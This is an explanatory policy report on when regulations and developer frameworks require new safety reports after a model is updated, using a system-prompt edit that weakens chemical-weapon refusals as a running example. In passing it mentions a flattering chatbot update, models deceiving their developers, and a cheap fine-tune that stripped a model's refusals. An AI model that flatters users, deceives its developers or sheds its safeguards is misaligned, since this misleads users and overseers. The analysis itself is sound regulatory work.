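California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

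Later training counts towards this total, so an update can turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. This would happen if a company used 9 × 10²⁵ calculations for the original training and then 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶.

Most of the report is basic information such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card.

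SB 53 requires a report when a model is "substantially modified", but it doesn't define the term. Each large developer decides which modifications are substantial enough to require a report, and must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides.

New York copied this arrangement when it amended its RAISE Act. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, and breaking its own framework counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer could easily break a promise to issue a new report whenever refusals fell by two points, but it could nearly always argue that it had kept a promise to issue one after "meaningful" changes.

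The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same trigger. It also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would make successive versions easier to compare. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the act doesn't define a substantial modification either. Companies won't have to define it themselves for the first year, because the duty to publish a framework starts only in January 2028, but large developers already need a framework for California.

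Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. An auditor could check whether a company has consistently applied its own test for substantial changes, which outsiders can't do from published reports.

#### Do prompts and live tests count?

The three laws don't mention system prompts or routing. The more natural reading is that a new prompt doesn't modify the model, unless a company's framework provides otherwise, because the laws identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications. A lawyer could argue that prompts and routing are covered, since the laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs,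 and the prompt is arguably part of that system.

Under all three laws, giving a model to outsiders isn't deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Lawmakers probably had outside safety testers in mind, but a company could argue that a live A/B test on 1 per cent of its users is also an evaluation, even though those users came to the chatbot for help.

Companies that only host or build on other developers' models have no duties of this kind in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A host could add its own filters or compress a model without having to publish a report.

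The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update today, it might have to publish a report on weapons and hacking, but not on flattery. It also would not have to report the harm as a critical safety incident, because that category covers only catastrophic harm, certain injuries and deaths involving stolen weights or loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

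### How the European Union treats updates

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply another way.

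Under the Code's safety chapter, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe a change has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer and new uses of the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before release.

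This trigger covers more than the American one because it depends on whether the old safety argument still holds, whatever part of the system has changed. Changes to tools and reasoning settings clearly count if their effects are large enough. The Code doesn't list prompt edits among its examples, but it includes changes in a model's "propensities", or how it tends to behave. If a provider argued that its model was acceptable partly because it refused 99 per cent of weapons requests, a prompt that weakened those refusals would undermine the argument.

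Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed in the relevant ways, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

To use this last exemption, the provider must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk. The model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on quick tests of dangerous abilities. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. Models that qualify can go through a lighter evaluation without independent outside testers. The new prompt in the example would pass the quick tests, because it doesn't teach the model any chemistry, but it should fail the condition on safeguards.

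#### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's own later versions of a model as the same model. Everything the provider builds on one large initial training run, before or after release, belongs to that model's lifecycle. A provider such as OpenAI therefore can't avoid its duties by calling an update minor. It must keep the model's existing documents up to date, but it doesn't have to prepare a new set for each update.

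Companies that modify someone else's model have much more freedom. They generally become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This spares thousands of small businesses from regulation, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals by training it for one pass over a set of harmless examples. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For 7 billion weights and roughly 5 million tokens, that is 2.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Meta had trained the original on 2 trillion tokens, so a third of its computation was about 2.8 × 10²² calculations, more than 100,000 times as many as Qi and colleagues used.

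Abraham and Bucknall point out that the guideline is mainly about fine-tuning and doesn't address many other changes. Changing a system prompt requires no training, so a company could rewrite its supplier's prompt every day without getting closer to the threshold.

### What developers require of themselves

California relies on each company's own definition of when a model is "substantially modified", but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no test for this. The document, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. Its only rule on updating reports is for models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI could argue that the same rule also covers California, but the document doesn't state this.

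The framework also describes the EU's rule more narrowly than the Code does. OpenAI wrote that it would not consider a six-monthly update necessary if a model's "capabilities" had not materially changed. The Code's exemption also requires that the model's propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. If a model starts refusing fewer dangerous requests, its propensities have changed but its capabilities have not, so the Code could require an update when OpenAI's version would not.

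OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed, and may use them to decide whether a full update is necessary. For harmful manipulation, the category closest to flattery and emotional dependence, the company believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. People would then encounter a more manipulative update before OpenAI had measured the problem.

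Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests covered models during development and before deployment. The framework covers updates that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It also covers major changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, if they make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model approached a critical threshold for hacking.

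#### Reviews between stages

OpenAI introduced another trigger in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, the model is kept in an isolated environment. Staff use comes with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against large-scale misuse.

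This rule is easier to apply than a test of whether a change is substantial, because it is clear when a model reaches a new group of people. It suits retrained models, which start in research and have to go through both reviews. But editing the prompt of a model that is already public doesn't move it to a new stage, so the edit requires neither review unless OpenAI treats the edited product as a new release.

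The company has also proposed an earlier trigger. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledged that making such arguments equally rigorous for AI would be difficult.

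#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to have numerical triggers for reassessing their models. Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies now use triggers that depend more on judgement.

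| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 and May 2026 | February 2026 | September 2025 |
| Main trigger | A danger threshold or deployment change that earlier reports don't cover | A significantly more capable model | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Regular review | Every six months for its most capable models | A risk report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
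| Who decides | Leadership, advised by a safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |

Judgement can work better than a numerical limit, since a small amount of training may have a large effect. But outsiders could at least ask whether a company had exceeded a fourfold limit, whereas they would find it much harder to dispute the company's opinion that an update brought no "meaningful" new capabilities. At all three companies, people inside the firm that wants to release the update also make the final decision.

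The main triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern what a model can do, so they mostly miss updates that change only what it is willing to do. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly fill this gap, though possibly months after the change. After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change, which is a better trigger for such edits. Anthropic made that promise to protect the quality of Claude's work, so the evaluations would need to include refusals and other safety measures to catch these updates.

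### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt for years with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI devices that improve with new data, this could mean a new application for every retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

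In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software every year and add one new brand of scanner. Each new version must find at least 90 per cent of strokes in a set of scans that the developers have never used for training, with no lower rate for women or older patients, and raise no more false alarms than before. If it passes, the company releases it and tells hospitals what has changed. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. The company would have to apply again before the software could also look for tumours.

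The EU has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in the initial conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

#### Would this work for a chatbot?

The stroke software has one job, and doctors can check whether it was right. People use a general-purpose chatbot for tax questions, break-ups and computer code, among other things, so no plan could contain a pass mark for every use. Retraining can also damage behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan, as Goel and colleagues found with judgement about privacy. A change control plan that relied on their test of harmful requests would have approved the damaged models.

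The idea works better for settings that have a measurable range. A provider could test its model at the shortest and longest thinking times it expects to use, plus several in between, and get approval for that range. Kaplan's results suggest that the shortest setting matters most, because long reasoning can hide bad tendencies. Under such a plan, OpenAI would have been in breach as soon as its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended setting took the thinking time below the approved minimum. Software could have detected this without anyone having to notice worse answers.

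Changes to system prompts are harder to approve in advance because wording has no minimum and maximum value to test. The word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code looked harmless and passed several weeks of internal tests. A plan could allow any new wording that passes a fixed set of tests, but whoever approved the plan would be approving the tests rather than the wording.

The closest equivalent for weights is the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which certifies a region of weight settings in advance. It has worked only for small trainable parts, so a regulator couldn't yet use it to approve future versions of a whole chatbot. Change control plans are more promising for narrow products built on general models, such as an assistant that only books hospital appointments, because the company can list the permitted tasks and count the errors.

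Someone would also have to approve the plans. The FDA can keep an unapproved medical device off the market, but none of the three state laws requires a regulator to approve a model or an update before release. A company could still adopt the method voluntarily and publish its plan, which would let outsiders see whether a later update stayed within it.

### Three triggers instead of one

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each linked to a different duty. They designed the proposal around EU law, but it would also suit other rules.

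The capability trigger leads to a full new evaluation when a change shifts benchmark results beyond a set limit, gives the model a new dangerous ability, or significantly alters how often the model refuses requests in a fixed safety test. Despite its name, the trigger would therefore catch changes in refusal behavior as well as ability.

When the drift trigger is met, the provider must update its documentation. Testers check for drift by comparing the model's answers to a large set of prompts before and after a change and measuring how much the answers differ. They don't have to establish whether the new answers are worse.

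The component trigger covers any change to the system prompt, filters, search tools, routing, tool access, reasoning budget or tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), and requires only a log entry within a fixed period. With a short deadline, it would have put the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time on record much sooner. It might not have helped with Grok's old instructions, because the engineers didn't know that their code update had added them to the prompt. To record such accidents, software would have to create the log from the text the model actually receives.

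The main advantage of the proposal is that the duty grows with the evidence of risk. A provider can log a spelling correction in a prompt with one line, but must run a full evaluation after a large drop in refusals. Abraham and Bucknall leave open two difficult choices, which are where to set the numerical limits and which behaviours matter. If a provider makes 200 harmless changes a year and the drift test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it will update its documentation unnecessarily about ten times. A looser limit would reduce this work but miss more real drift.

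The researchers also see a weakness in their proposal. If the test questions are fixed, providers may optimise for them while their models get worse at everything else. A company could do this without cheating, by fixing only the failures the test reveals. Regulators could change the questions regularly or give secret ones to trusted outsiders, but the researchers expect this only to reduce the problem. New questions also make versions harder to compare, so a regulator could use some permanent questions to measure drift and some new ones to check for gaming.

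Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers would probably resist, because the triggers would add costs and make it harder to change products quickly. They reply that aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Those industries change their products much less often than AI companies do, so the component log would have to be largely automatic.

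### One prompt edit under every rule

The table shows how these rules apply to the edit that made the chatbot more willing to help with a chemical weapon. The provider is assumed to be a large developer that has signed the EU's Code.

| Rule | Does the edit trigger it? | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the company's framework treats it as substantial | Transparency report | By release |
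| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | Transparency report, machine-readable in Illinois | By release |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the safety argument relied on refusals | New risk assessment and updated Model Report | Before release |
| OpenAI | Possibly, if earlier safeguard reports no longer apply | Review by the safety group | Before release |
| Anthropic | Probably not immediately | Coverage in a regular risk report | Within months |
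| Google DeepMind | Probably not, without new capabilities | None specified | None |
| FDA change control plan | Only for a chatbot regulated as a medical device | The plan's tests, or possibly a new application | Before release |
| Three-trigger proposal | Yes | Log entry, plus full evaluation if the fall in refusals is significant | Fixed period for the log |

The answers would be different if the edit had weakened refusals to describe suicide methods. Such an edit could lead to many deaths in separate incidents, but the American laws count only deaths from a single incident. The EU's Code requires every signatory to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not this one. The company frameworks focus on similar dangers. Only the three-trigger proposal, which is not law, would clearly cover this edit.

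Most of the rules also depend on the company knowing what its edit did. The provider in the example wanted fewer pointless refusals, so it might have tested only harmless chemistry questions. Without testing dangerous requests, its staff would see no reason to call the change substantial or to doubt their Model Report. A component trigger avoids this problem because it applies as soon as the prompt changes, before anyone knows whether the new version is more dangerous.
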